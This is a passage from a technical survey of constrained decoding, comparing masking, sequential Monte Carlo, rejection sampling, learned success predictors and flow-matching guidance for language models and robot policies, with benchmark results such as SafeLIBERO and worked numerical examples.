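Stopping ASAp early can be worse than not correcting at all. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, gave ASAp 100 samples for each of 14 grammars that describe small formulas over binary numbers. Its average divergence from the exact distribution was 0.35 nats, compared with 0.16 for ordinary masking, and it was worse on 11 of the 14 grammars. A likely reason is that ASAp lowers its estimates only for beginnings it has already tried, so untried ones keep an estimate of 1 and look more promising than they are.

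### Predicting the chance of success

A decoder could also estimate h directly before each choice. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this. One test uses balanced brackets with at most 16 characters and three levels of nesting, which allows 988 strings. The paper measures total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. The figures below come from a toy language model.

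| How the decoder estimates h | Distance from exact conditioning | Extra model calls per position |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate (ordinary mask) | 0.418 | 0 |
| One token ahead, reusing current probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| One token ahead, with new probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| 4 simulated continuations per option | 0.047 | 43.2 |
| 8 simulated continuations per option | 0.018 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation in advance | 0.014 | 0 |

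The remaining 0.014 is sampling noise. Looking one token ahead adds almost no computation, but it increased the distance on three of four small JSON formats, for example from 0.577 to 0.604. In these formats a single token can completely change what may follow, so the current probabilities are a poor guide to those at the next position.

Nie and colleagues prove that calculating h exactly for general context-free grammars is at least as hard as counting all solutions to a problem, which has no known efficient method. The calculation is easy when a small automaton describes the rule and the model's probabilities are simple. In one of their examples, a model that writes a one with probability 0.7 must produce a string of 30 binary digits with at most 15 ones. There are 614 million valid strings, but the automaton has only 496 states, and a program fills in the table in less than a millisecond.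 The mask lets the model write ones with probability 0.7 until it has used all 15, then allows only zeros, much as the corridor robot uses up its slack. Exact conditioning instead starts with a probability of 0.48 for a one.

When success is rare, even small absolute errors in h matter. Suppose every estimate is within δ of the true value, and let m be the average h over the permitted options, weighted by their masked probabilities. Nie and colleagues prove that the total variation distance at this step is at most δ / (m − δ) if m > δ. At the start of the corridor, m is 1.76 per million, so the bound is useful only if the errors are well below one in a million. Simulated continuations can't provide this accuracy, because the decoder would need an average of about 62,000 to see one success after a left move and about 6 million after a right move. With eight continuations per option, both estimates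 would almost certainly be zero.

Özgü and colleagues train a small model to predict h instead. Their method, SHIM, draws 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the language model and labels each as valid or invalid. A logistic regression learns to predict this label from the state of the grammar parser, the partly written word and the next token. The decoder multiplies the masked probabilities by the prediction and rescales the results. Since the mask still removes invalid tokens, a bad prediction affects only the choice among permitted ones.

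On the 14 grammars, this reduced the average divergence from 0.16 to 0.04. An output took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Özgü and colleagues suggest that SHIM was faster than masking because it avoided choices that force a long completion. In tests on four database queries, the divergence fell for three but rose from 0.25 to 0.38 for the only query that joined two tables.

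An engineer could build something similar for a robot, with the robot's position, the automaton's state and the number of steps left as inputs. But training the model requires examples of success. At a success rate of 1.76 per million, 1,000 unconstrained runs would almost certainly contain none, and the model would learn to predict that success never happens.

### Running several candidates side by side

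Sequential Monte Carlo develops several candidates in parallel and keeps shifting computation towards the more promising ones. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to language models. The version that Loula and colleagues use repeats three operations on a set of candidates, called particles:

1. Extend each particle by one token with an ordinary mask.
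2. Multiply its weight by the total probability that the base model gave to the permitted tokens.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the old one, in proportion to their weights.

If a check takes too much compute to run on every possible token, the decoder runs it only on the particles and includes the result in the second operation.

If ten particles start in the corridor, about eight of them will have moved right twice after two steps and have no slack left. At the third step, their only permitted move has a base probability of 0.1, so their weights fall to 0.1. The other two still have both moves available and keep a weight of 1. When the decoder draws ten new particles, about seven are copies of these two. The method corrects for the policy's tendency to move right early, but only after most particles have used up their slack.

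Without the third operation, the method becomes importance sampling, which weights the particles only at the end. Loula and colleagues note that the number of particles needed then grows exponentially with the divergence of the exact distribution from the one that generates the particles. In the corridor, the exact distribution differs from the masked one by about 12.1 nats, which corresponds to about 180,000 particles, only about a third of the 570,000 attempts needed without a mask.

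Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten particles. For database queries, accuracy was 53.1 percent without constraints, 55.9 percent with a grammar mask, 59.7 percent when weights corrected the mask's bias, and 62.0 percent when the decoder also checked whether each column belonged to the right table. In a second task, the model had to write the goal of a planning problem in formal notation. Accuracy was 8.6 percent with the grammar mask and 8.3 percent with the weights added, but a check that simulated a known plan, together with resampling, raised it to 41.9 percent. Loula and colleagues describe the gains from the weights alone as modest. Almost all of the improvement on the planning task came from extra information about the right answer and from using it early.

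### Checking fewer options

A mask has to check every option, which is slow when the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens or each check involves a simulation. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder that checks only the tokens it draws. If a token is invalid, the decoder removes it and draws again from the rest. The first valid token has exactly the same distribution as under a mask.

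Sequential Monte Carlo also needs the total probability of the permitted options, which the decoder no longer knows. For the robot that steps forward with probability 0.6, left with 0.3 and right with 0.1, this total is 0.4 when the forward step is forbidden. To estimate the total, the decoder continues into a second round of draws until it finds a valid token again. It then subtracts the probability of the tokens rejected in the first round from 1, and divides the result by 1 plus the number of rejections in both rounds.

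| What the decoder draws | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forward in the first round | 0.60 | 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 |
| Forward only in the second round | 0.24 | 1 / 2 = 0.5 |
| No forward step in either round | 0.16 | 1 / 1 = 1.0 |

Each estimate is wrong, but their average is the correct value, 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 1.0 = 0.4. Lipkin and colleagues prove that the estimates are always right on average, and sequential Monte Carlo only requires this of them.

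On a pattern-matching task, drawing took 0.13 seconds per output and full masking took 6.91 seconds, with about the same accuracy. Drawing could also speed up Yüksel and Aksaray's decoder, which simulates a second policy for each of the robot's six moves. If the base policy's first choice passes the test, which is likely while there is plenty of time, the decoder could skip the other five simulations.

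Lipkin and colleagues also compared the masked distribution with the corrected one, using five particles for the correction:

| Task | Masked distribution | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in a given JSON format | 0.781 | 0.903 |
| Planning goals | 0.18 | 0.528 |
| Database queries | 0.569 | 0.608 |
| Molecules (score for drug-likeness) | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| Pattern matching | 0.993 | 0.990 |

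In the last two tasks, the mask permits a token only if a valid completion can follow it. In the other three, the mask can let the model into a dead end, which the correction helps it avoid. Much of the benefit may therefore come from finishing with a valid output at all, rather than from reproducing the model's preferences. Yüksel and Aksaray's mask already rules out dead ends as long as its predictions are correct, so a correction could hardly improve compliance and could only change which of the successful runs the robot takes.

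### Using a simpler model to calculate the future

h can't be calculated exactly for a large neural network, but it may be possible for a simpler model trained to imitate the network. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) presents a method called Ctrl-G, which trains a hidden Markov model for this purpose. Such a model moves at random between a fixed set of internal states and produces each token with probabilities that depend only on the current state. If a finite automaton describes the requirement, a program can combine the model's states with the automaton's and calculate h by working backwards, as in the corridor. Ctrl-G takes the probability of each token from the language model and the chance of satisfying the requirement afterwards from the hidden Markov model.

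With this method, a language model with 7 billion parameters, combined with a hidden Markov model with 2 billion, outperformed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at inserting text under logical constraints. Özgü and colleagues point out that learning an approximation of everything the language model might write takes a lot of computation, and that the method can't directly handle grammars with unlimited nesting, such as the full grammar of SQL.

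*A Tractable Inference Perspective of Offline RL* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Trifle, the closest application to action policies. Trifle is designed for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded runs without further trials. Like the 2021 sequence models, it generates actions that should lead to a high total reward. Liu and colleagues argue that an accurate sequence model isn't enough for this, because the recorded behaviour and the environment are both partly random. The decoder also needs to calculate how likely actions are to lead to a high reward, and rough estimates lose much of the benefit of an accurate model. Trifle therefore uses generative models that can calculate these probabilities exactly.

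Trifle achieved the best result on seven of nine standard simulated locomotion tasks, and also outperformed earlier methods in random environments and on tasks with safety limits. These results show that calculating future outcomes can improve a policy's actions as well as a model's text. But Trifle conditions on reward instead of a logical formula, and it learns its model from recorded runs of the task, whereas the base policies discussed here are large, already trained, and take camera images as input.

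### Actions that a robot cannot take back

For a robot, any method that tries out several runs has to do so in simulation, because the robot can't recover time lost driving the wrong way, whereas a language model can discard drafts it doesn't want. Simulation is simple for the corridor because the base policy always uses the same probabilities. A household policy chooses its moves from what it sees, so the simulation would also have to generate camera images for places the robot hasn't reached.

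Even if such images are available, the decoder needs a lot of computation. With eight simulated continuations for each of six moves and a deadline 60 steps away, it would evaluate the base policy almost 2,900 times before the first move. Yüksel and Aksaray avoid these evaluations by simulating only the second policy.

A simple model of the base policy's movements might be good enough. An engineer could record how often the policy turns or drives forward at each position on the map, then calculate h from these frequencies. This would also work for events that never occur in the recordings. For example, a few hundred steps in the corridor are enough to estimate that the robot moves left about once in ten steps, and the engineer can then calculate the chance of reaching the charger.

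In the corridor, the result would be fairly robust to estimation errors. If the engineer estimated the probability of a left move as 0.12 instead of 0.10, the calculated chance of success would be more than three times too high. But the probability of opening with a left move would fall only from 0.92 to 0.89, because the error raises the estimated chance of success after either opening move. Estimation would be harder in a house, where what the policy does at a given position also depends on its instruction and on what it has already seen.

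Exact conditioning also assumes that the actions determine the run. If the robot's wheels can slip, they slip less often in the distribution over successful runs than they would by chance. The decoder can choose actions that make success likely, but it can't control whether the wheels slip, so the rule no longer guarantees success, even if every value of h is correct.

### When fidelity is worth having

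The base policy's preferences hardly matter when the requirements leave it almost no choice. *FactorSpec* (Su, Xiang and Zhang, 2026) uses an exact mask to generate records whose fields depend on each other, such as a travel plan whose dates must fit the flights. Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, wrote a valid plan for 10 percent of the trips by itself and for 14 percent after retries with feedback. With the mask, every plan was valid. The paper states that masking gives a different distribution from exact conditioning, but the rules determine 99.98 percent of the tokens in these travel problems, and both methods produce the same answer when only one is possible.

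In other cases, exact conditioning preserves an unwanted preference. Nie and colleagues repeated their bracket test with Qwen3-8B and found that the masked and exact distributions were almost completely different, with a total variation distance above 0.99. But the exact distribution put nearly all of its probability on the empty string, which counts as balanced, so a decoder that followed it would almost always output nothing.

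A robot could satisfy a rule in a similar way. Suppose it must close the fridge whenever it opens it. The base policy opens the fridge in half of all runs, usually to fetch something, and closes it in only one in a hundred of those. Runs in which the fridge stays shut satisfy the rule automatically, so exact conditioning reduces the share of runs in which the robot opens the fridge from 50 percent to about 1 percent. A feasibility mask would still let the robot open the fridge in half of all runs, then make it close the door. The masked policy has a larger Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base policy, but it is more useful to someone who wants the robot to fetch something from the fridge.

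The base policy's preferences are more valuable when they reflect how well a run serves the original task. Loula and colleagues found that methods closer to the exact distribution also tended to give more accurate results, especially for database queries. In the corridor, aiming to arrive early is useful because a robot on course to reach the charger with four steps to spare can still make it if its wheels slip. But the masked robot gets two cells further to the right, where the object probably is. Which run is better depends on how much the operator values a safe arrival relative to a longer search, which the base policy's probabilities don't reflect.

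Training may be the better choice when the base policy is poor at the task. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains a language model with 1 billion parameters to work well under a grammar, then generates each answer once, always taking the most probable permitted token. On the Gloss test, it scored about 0.55, compared with 0.339 for greedy decoding with the comparison model and 0.236 for sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles. None of the sampling methods tested improved meaningfully on greedy decoding on Gloss, although two of them used the same signal during generation that *GrammarRL* uses only in training.

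For a requirement such as docking at a charger, the few unconstrained runs that succeed do so by accident. They show how the base policy is most likely to reach the charger by chance, which may be a poor guide to reaching it while also searching for an alarm clock. A direct test would run the same household policy with a feasibility mask and with an approximation of exact conditioning, then compare how often the robot finds the object. Yüksel and Aksaray's experiments include only the mask.

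## Correcting continuous motions while they are being generated

The decoders described so far all choose from a list of actions or tokens, each with its own probability. Policies that generate an action chunk by denoising have no such list to mask. But each denoising update produces an unfinished motion that a program can inspect and change before the next update.

### One update of a flow-matching policy

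Flow matching is a common way to train such a policy. The training program takes a demonstrated action chunk A₁ and random noise A₀ of the same shape, and mixes them according to the flow time τ, which runs from 0 to 1:

A(τ) = (1 − τ) · A₀ + τ · A₁

A neural network receives the mixture, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict the velocity A₁ − A₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To generate a new chunk, the policy starts from fresh noise and makes n updates, each adding the predicted velocity divided by n. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used ten updates to generate chunks of 50 actions, or one second of motion at 50 actions per second.

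For example, suppose people have demonstrated how to move a robot hand past a bottle. Half of them passed it 10 centimetres to the left and half 10 centimetres to the right. To keep the arithmetic short, let the whole chunk be a single number, +1 for the left route and −1 for the right. With four updates and a starting noise of 0.5, a perfectly trained network gives this run:

| Flow time | Current value | Estimated finished value | Velocity | Value after update |
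|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.17 | −0.28 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 1.00 |

The estimated finished value is the current value plus (1 − τ) times the velocity. It starts at 0, the average of the two routes, because training on squared error makes the network predict the average over all demonstrations that fit its inputs. A hand that followed this average would hit the bottle. As the updates continue, the current value increasingly fits the left route, and the last update completes it. Starting from −0.5 would lead to the right route. The noise therefore determines the route, and the operator has no probabilities for "left" and "right" to adjust.

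### Fixing part of the motion

One way to impose a requirement is to write part of the answer in advance. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced this for robot planning with a model called Diffuser. Diffuser uses diffusion, a close relative of flow matching, and generates all the states and actions of a plan together. If the plan has to end at a charger, the program writes the robot's current position into the first state and the charger's position into the last. It repeats this after every denoising step, and the model fills in the rest of the plan. The technique comes from image editing, where it is called inpainting.

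Fixing the last state of a plan is an achievement requirement. Every plan generated this way ends in that state, but the robot reaches it only if the planned actions lead to the planned states. The vision-language-action models discussed here generate only actions, usually for a second or less, so an operator can fix actions in their output but not a destination.

Real-time chunking corrects a robot's motion while it is being generated, to keep the robot moving smoothly. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) used π0.5, a successor of π0 that needed about 0.1 seconds to generate a chunk of actions. By the time a new chunk was ready, the robot had executed about six more actions from the old one. If the old chunk passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, switching between them causes a sudden jerk. Real-time chunking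 therefore requires the new chunk to begin with the actions that the robot will have executed by the time the chunk is ready.

The method pushes the chunk towards these actions at each update instead of overwriting them. It estimates the finished chunk, compares the estimate with the rest of the old chunk, and adds a correction to the velocity that reduces the difference. Each action has a weight, which is 1 for the first four actions in a chunk of 16 with a delay of four. The weight then falls to 0.71 for the fifth action, 0.19 for the eighth and 0.01 for the eleventh, and is zero for the last five, which the old chunk doesn't cover. Fixing only the first few actions gave too weak a signal, and the new chunk could still switch to a different route. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes the result as partial agreement with the earlier actions, so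 the method doesn't guarantee an exact match.

Black and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. With up to 0.2 seconds of added delay, the robot worked as fast as before, whereas a robot that paused between chunks became steadily slower. Averaging overlapping chunks failed completely at these delays because the arms swung strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. The bottle example suggests that averaging is risky because the average of two good routes can lead to a collision.

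These results show that a program can intervene at every update of a large pretrained policy without degrading its performance. But the requirement was easy to meet, because the policy's output only had to agree with its own earlier plan.

### Pushing the motion with a gradient

For other requirements, the program needs a score that measures how well a chunk meets them. The gradient of the score is the direction in which a small change to the chunk would raise the score fastest. Gradient guidance multiplies this gradient by a strength that the operator chooses and adds the result to each update. Diffuser also used this kind of guidance, with predicted reward as the score.

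In theory, guidance can reproduce exact conditioning. At each update, the program adds the gradient of the logarithm of the chance of success, instead of multiplying probabilities by that chance. For example, the operator may need the hand to pass the bottle on the right because a full glass stands on the left. If the motion starts again from 0.5, the correct push to the right is 1.0 at the first update, 1.4 at the second, 1.1 at the third and zero at the fourth, when the route is already settled. The motion ends at exactly −1, the demonstrated right route.

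These values are easy to calculate for one number and two routes, but not for a real policy. In practice, the program uses an approximate score, and the operator has to tune the strength. A constant push in the bottle example gives these results:

| Push to the right | Finished value | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | passes on the left |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | passes on the left |
| 0.5 | −0.22 | hits the bottle |
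| 1.0 | −1.25 | passes on the right, further out than any demonstration |

A weak push does no harm but doesn't help, while a medium one leaves the value between the two routes because the network has too few updates left to move it to either side. More updates would reduce this problem but make the policy slower.

Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, use the robustness of a signal temporal logic formula as the score. Robustness depends on the robot's states, which their policy doesn't generate, so they train a world model, a neural network that serves as the dynamics model, on the same data as the policy. The program runs the unfinished chunk through the world model, computes the robustness of the predicted states, and then computes the gradient of that robustness with respect to the actions.

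In their test, a simulated arm had to pick up a can and drop it into a box while keeping the can within 5 degrees of upright. The results cover 50 runs:

| Method | Runs that broke the rule | Average tilt | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 84% | 8.5° | 100% |
| Best of several finished chunks | 82% | 8.4° | 98% |
| Guidance during generation | 4% | 1.9° | 100% |

Using the same score to choose among finished chunks hardly helped, probably because few of them kept the can upright. Guidance could change the motion during generation, so it depended less on drawing a good sample. But some of the improvement may have come from the few gradient steps that Zoellner and colleagues took on the chunk after generating it.

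The test covers one task and one rule. The rule is well suited to guidance because the can's tilt is immediately detectable and a small rotation corrects it. A rule with a deadline 60 steps away would extend beyond what the policy generates in one chunk. Zoellner and colleagues leave such rules to future work and suggest handling them with a model that predicts the next state of the formula's automaton instead of the next physical state.

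Guidance can also make a policy carry out a motion it would rarely produce by itself. *Zero-Shot VLA Adaptation with Retrieved Guidance* (Kim, Pham and Jayaraman, 2026) describes a program, RAGu, that pushes a frozen policy towards a recorded demonstration of a similar task. RAGu shifts recorded hand paths to fit the objects in the new scene. From the paths that remain, it picks the one that needs the smallest push, on the assumption that the policy can follow it most easily. The score at each update is the distance between this path and the one that the estimated finished chunk would produce.

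On five real tasks with ten attempts each, RAGu raised the success rate of π0.5 from 20 to 80 percent. Omniguide, which pushes the same policy towards a few goal points chosen by a vision-language model, reached 40 percent. The gap was especially large for wiping a table, where RAGu succeeded every time and Omniguide in 30 percent of attempts. Omniguide lifted the towel off the table between two goal points. On three simulated tasks, RAGu raised the success rate from 5.3 to 25.3 percent.

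These results are the clearest support for using guidance to generate actions, but much of the content of those actions came from outside the policy. The instruction still specified the task, and the recorded path showed how to do it. The path plays the same role as Yüksel and Aksaray's second policy, which could already reach the charger.

### Filtering finished actions with a barrier function

Projection, a third way to impose a constraint, replaces a forbidden motion with the nearest permitted one. Using it to prevent collisions requires a precise condition for which motions are permitted. A control barrier function can provide this condition.

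A barrier function B assigns a number to each state that is positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For a robot hand, B can be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin. The condition limits how fast this number may fall from one step to the next:

B(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · B(now), with γ between 0 and 1.

If the hand is 10 centimetres outside the margin and γ is 0.1, it must be at least 9 centimetres outside after the next step. If γ is 0.9, it must be at least 1 centimetre outside. If B starts positive and every step satisfies the condition, B never becomes negative. A small γ makes the hand slow down early, and a γ of 1 only forbids entering the margin.

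*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called AEGIS built on this principle. A vision-language model identifies the object in the scene most likely to be in the way. An object detector and depth cameras then locate it, and AEGIS encloses the object and the robot's hand in ellipsoids. Whenever the policy's next action would break the barrier condition, AEGIS replaces it with the closest action that doesn't. Computing the replacement takes about 0.4 milliseconds.

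If the ellipsoids enclose the obstacle and the hand, and the hand starts in a safe position, the hand can't hit the obstacle. The guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the arm. It also fails if the vision-language model picks the wrong object or the cameras underestimate the obstacle's size.

AEGIS checks only the next action. It changes nothing until a collision is close and may then need to make a large correction. The policy then has to continue from a position its training may not have covered.

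### Correcting the predicted path at every update

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, check the whole chunk and do so while π0.5 is still generating it. The chunk contains ten actions, and the policy generates it in ten updates. Each update works as follows:

1. The policy updates the chunk as usual.
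2. The program adds up the ten movements to predict the path of the hand.
3. It calculates B at every point of this path and tests the barrier condition between neighbouring points.
4. If the condition fails anywhere, an optimizer looks for the smallest change to the ten movements that satisfies it everywhere.
5. The policy's next update starts from the corrected chunk.

The size of a change is the sum of the squares of its parts, so many small corrections count for less than a single large one that adds up to the same amount. Suppose only the last of ten points on the path is too close to a bottle, by 5 centimetres. With γ at 1, the smallest change moves each of the ten actions by half a centimetre, for a total of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. Changing only the last action by 5 centimetres would give a total of 25. A filter that checks one action at a time has to make this larger change, because it doesn't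 detect the problem until the last action. The optimization takes less than a millisecond.

The last operation in the list lets the policy respond to the correction. Suppose that in the earlier example the hand has to pass at least 5 centimetres to the right of the bottle's centre, so the value must be −0.5 or lower. A filter applied at the end would move the finished value from 1.00 to −0.50, the nearest permitted value, although no demonstrator passed that close to the bottle. Correcting after every update gives a different result:

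| Update | Value proposed by the policy | Value after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.41 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

After two corrections, the value fits the right route better than the left, and the network completes that route without further correction. The constraint required only 5 centimetres of distance, and the other 5 came from the demonstrations.

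Later updates can respond to a correction only if the violation appears early enough. If the rule instead required a value of at most 0.6, the first three updates of the original run would comply, and only the last would break the rule, by reaching 1.00. With no updates left, the program would move the value to 0.6, just as a filter would.

Correcting too early could also cause unnecessary detours. English and colleagues test the unfinished chunk, whereas real-time chunking uses an estimate of the finished one. After the first of ten updates, the chunk is still mostly noise, so a path predicted from it may run into an obstacle that the finished motion would have avoided.

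### Results on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, a benchmark for these methods. It adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 simulated tasks, such as placing a bowl on a plate. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target and one with it in the path of the arm. Each version has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600. A collision doesn't end the episode, so the robot can still complete its task after one.

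Each cell below gives the percentage of episodes without a collision, followed by the percentage in which the robot completed its task.

| Tasks | Base policy | AEGIS | Correction during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3 / 59.8 | 75.5 / 73.3 | 76.5 / 76.8 |
| Goal | 23.8 / 54.3 | 81.5 / 75.3 | 88.3 / 87.3 |
| Object | 23.0 / 53.8 | 74.8 / 80.3 | 84.0 / 85.8 |
| Long | 12.8 / 35.8 | 79.6 / 43.8 | 82.5 / 76.8 |
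| All | 18.7 / 50.9 | 77.9 / 68.1 | 82.8 / 81.6 |

English and colleagues report improvements over AEGIS of 6.3 and 19.8 percent in their abstract. These are relative improvements, equivalent to 5.0 and 13.5 percentage points.

The comparison with AEGIS is uneven because AEGIS had to find the obstacles with cameras, while English and colleagues took their positions directly from the simulator. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions under AEGIS to errors in locating or measuring obstacles. In one set-up, AEGIS avoided a collision in 32 percent of episodes and the newer method in all of them, and AEGIS could easily have been choosing the wrong object. The newer method's better information about obstacles could therefore explain the whole 5-point difference in collision avoidance.

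It explains the result on long tasks less well. AEGIS avoided collisions there almost as often as the newer method, yet its task completion rate was 33 percentage points lower. English and colleagues argue that a long task brings the arm back to the obstacle several times, and that each late correction moves the policy further from familiar situations. This fits the numbers, but the time limits may also have differed, and a robot with more time can complete more tasks. Hu and colleagues stopped long episodes after 550 steps and all others after 300. English and colleagues report averages of up to 581 steps for long tasks and 484 for the others, so some of their episodes must have run past Hu and colleagues' limits.

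The results also varied widely between tasks. AEGIS avoided more collisions than the newer method in 14 of the 32 combinations of task and obstacle position, and had higher task success in four. When the robot had to pick up a bowl between a plate and a small dish, with the obstacle in its path, it succeeded in 88 percent of episodes with AEGIS and 70 percent with the newer method. English and colleagues explain that the obstacle forced the arm's joints into unusual positions. Their model covers only the hand, so it can't detect collisions of the forearm or elbow. In a task with a carton of chocolate pudding, their method avoided collisions in only 46 percent of episodes, compared with 78 percent for AEGIS. They suspect that using simplified shapes led them to underestimate the space the hand needed.

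The two methods differ both in how far ahead they look and in when they correct the motion. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to apply the same ten-step correction once, to the finished chunk, with the same obstacle positions and time limits.

### Why a constraint can raise task success

Constraints usually lowered task success in the household tests, because they closed off rooms or sent the robot on detours, but both methods raised it considerably on SafeLIBERO. Hu and colleagues explain that the base policy often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides or blocks the target object. The improvement was largest when the task was to put an object in a basket and the obstacle stood next to that object. The base policy succeeded in 36.5 percent of these episodes, compared with 84.0 percent with AEGIS and 90.5 percent with correction during generation.

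The constraint helps in these cases because it adds obstacle avoidance, which the task needs and the base policy lacks. The original tasks had few objects in the way, so they did little to train this skill. A rule against entering a bedroom does not similarly help a robot find an alarm clock.

AEGIS can also reduce task success. The results above come from a version of the benchmark in which the policy could move the hand but not rotate it. When Hu and colleagues allowed rotation as well, the base policy completed 54.3 percent of the long tasks alone and only 46.3 percent with AEGIS. They observed that after avoiding an obstacle, the hand was sometimes higher than in almost all the training data, and the policy then moved erratically. Avoiding a collision keeps the scene intact but can put the robot in an unfamiliar position, and on these tasks the second effect was larger.

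### Training the policy together with the constraint

A policy might handle corrections better if it was trained with them. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same constraints both during fine-tuning and when the robot runs the policy. The constraints limit the position of each arm joint and how far it may turn in one step.

ActSafeGuard shortens each update that would cross a limit so that it ends on the limit. Suppose a chunk has two values, 0.4 and 0.2, the next update would add 0.6 and 0.4, and the first value must not exceed 0.7. Only half of the update fits, so ActSafeGuard adds 0.3 and 0.2, giving 0.7 and 0.4. Projection would give 0.7 and 0.6, since it changes only the value that breaks the limit. Shortening preserves the direction of the update but also reduces the change to the second value. If the starting noise lies within the limits, every later version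 of the chunk does too.

When a limit cuts an update short, a longer update in the same direction would end at the same point. During training, the network can therefore reduce its error only by changing the update's direction, so it learns to move along the limit instead of against it.

Ma and colleagues set the limits to the smallest and largest values in the training demonstrations, so every demonstration complied. Even so, when they fine-tuned π0.5 on these demonstrations without a constraint, only 51 percent of its steps stayed within the position limits. Training on examples that obey a rule is clearly not enough to make a policy obey it. All the constrained methods complied at every step, with the following average success rates on four simulated tasks:

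| Method with π0.5 | Position limits | Position and speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| Projection at every update | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Clipping the finished chunk | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| ActSafeGuard | 80.3% | 81.5% |

The success rates for projection and clipping are too close to rank them. With Fast-WAM, the other policy in the study, clipping did better than projection under both kinds of limits. Correcting during generation is therefore not always better than correcting afterwards, despite the results on SafeLIBERO, possibly because staying within a joint limit doesn't require planning ahead, whereas a hand has to start moving around a bottle before reaching it. ActSafeGuard also had the highest average of the constrained methods with Fast-WAM, at 82.0 and 83.0 percent, compared with 79.5 and 81.8 percent for clipping. However, it beat the unconstrained policy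 only with π0.5. With Fast-WAM, the unconstrained policy scored 83.3 percent.

In another test, Ma and colleagues kept the shortening but made the training program treat its amount as fixed. Success at placing a shoe fell from 98 to 3 percent, probably because of a misleading training signal. With the amount treated as fixed, the network appears to reduce its error by predicting longer updates, which the limit then shortens even more. Ma and colleagues conclude instead that the policy must learn how its motions interact with the limits, but a policy trained without any constraint still succeeded in 84 percent of episodes with projection and 90 percent with clipping.

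On a real robot, ActSafeGuard guided a ball along an L-shaped track in all five attempts, while the unconstrained policy succeeded in four. The method depends on hand-written limits and, unlike the other methods in this section, requires further training. For joint limits as mild as these, clipping the finished chunk enforced the rule just as reliably, without measurably reducing π0.5's task success.

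## Building new tasks by ranking the policy's own proposals

A program can let the policy generate several complete action chunks and execute the one that scores best, instead of correcting a motion while the policy generates it. The result depends on how the program scores the chunks. Scoring them by robustness hardly helped Zoellner and colleagues keep a can upright. The later *hint²* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each chunk by how far it is likely to advance a task that may take hundreds of steps.

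### Conditions that are simply true or false

Suppose a robot arm has to turn on a light, and its policy generates actions in chunks of eight. The switch is about 60 actions away, so the light is still off at the end of every chunk. "The light is on" is either true or false, so its robustness has only two values, for example 1 and −1. A chunk that moves the hand towards the switch and one that moves it towards a drawer both score −1, so they tie in the ranking, and the gradient is zero.

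An engineer could use the distance between the hand and the switch instead, but would have to write such a substitute for every condition. Some conditions also have no obvious substitute. For example, how far a drawer is open doesn't change while the hand approaches and grips the handle.

The future-satisfaction probability would be a better score, but it is hard to learn for rare tasks. If a policy chooses at random among eight behaviours, a particular sequence of four occurs about once in 4,000 attempts. But each behaviour is chosen about one time in eight, so recordings contain many examples of it. Zoellner and colleagues therefore train a network to predict only which conditions a chunk will lead to next, and use an automaton to keep track of the sequence.

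### Scoring a chunk by the next event

In their simulated tabletop experiments, the program repeats these operations:

1. The policy generates 32 candidate chunks of eight actions each.
2. For each candidate, the network predicts how likely each condition is to hold after the next change in any condition.
3. The program uses these probabilities to calculate how likely each automaton state is to come next.
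4. It multiplies each state's probability by the value of that state and adds up the results.
5. The robot executes the chunk with the highest total, and the program updates the automaton with the conditions that now hold.

The network learns from recordings in which the next change may come long after the chunk ends. So it can predict that a chunk leads to the light being on even if the hand has only started to move towards the switch.

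The value of an automaton state is γ^d, where d is the smallest number of transitions to an accepting state and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. For the task "*a*, then later *b*" with γ = 0.9, the value is 0.81 at the start, 0.9 after *a*, and 1 after *b*. Suppose no chunk can bring about *b* yet. A chunk that leads to *a* with probability 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, and one that leads to *a* with probability 0.1 scores 0.819, so the robot executes the first.

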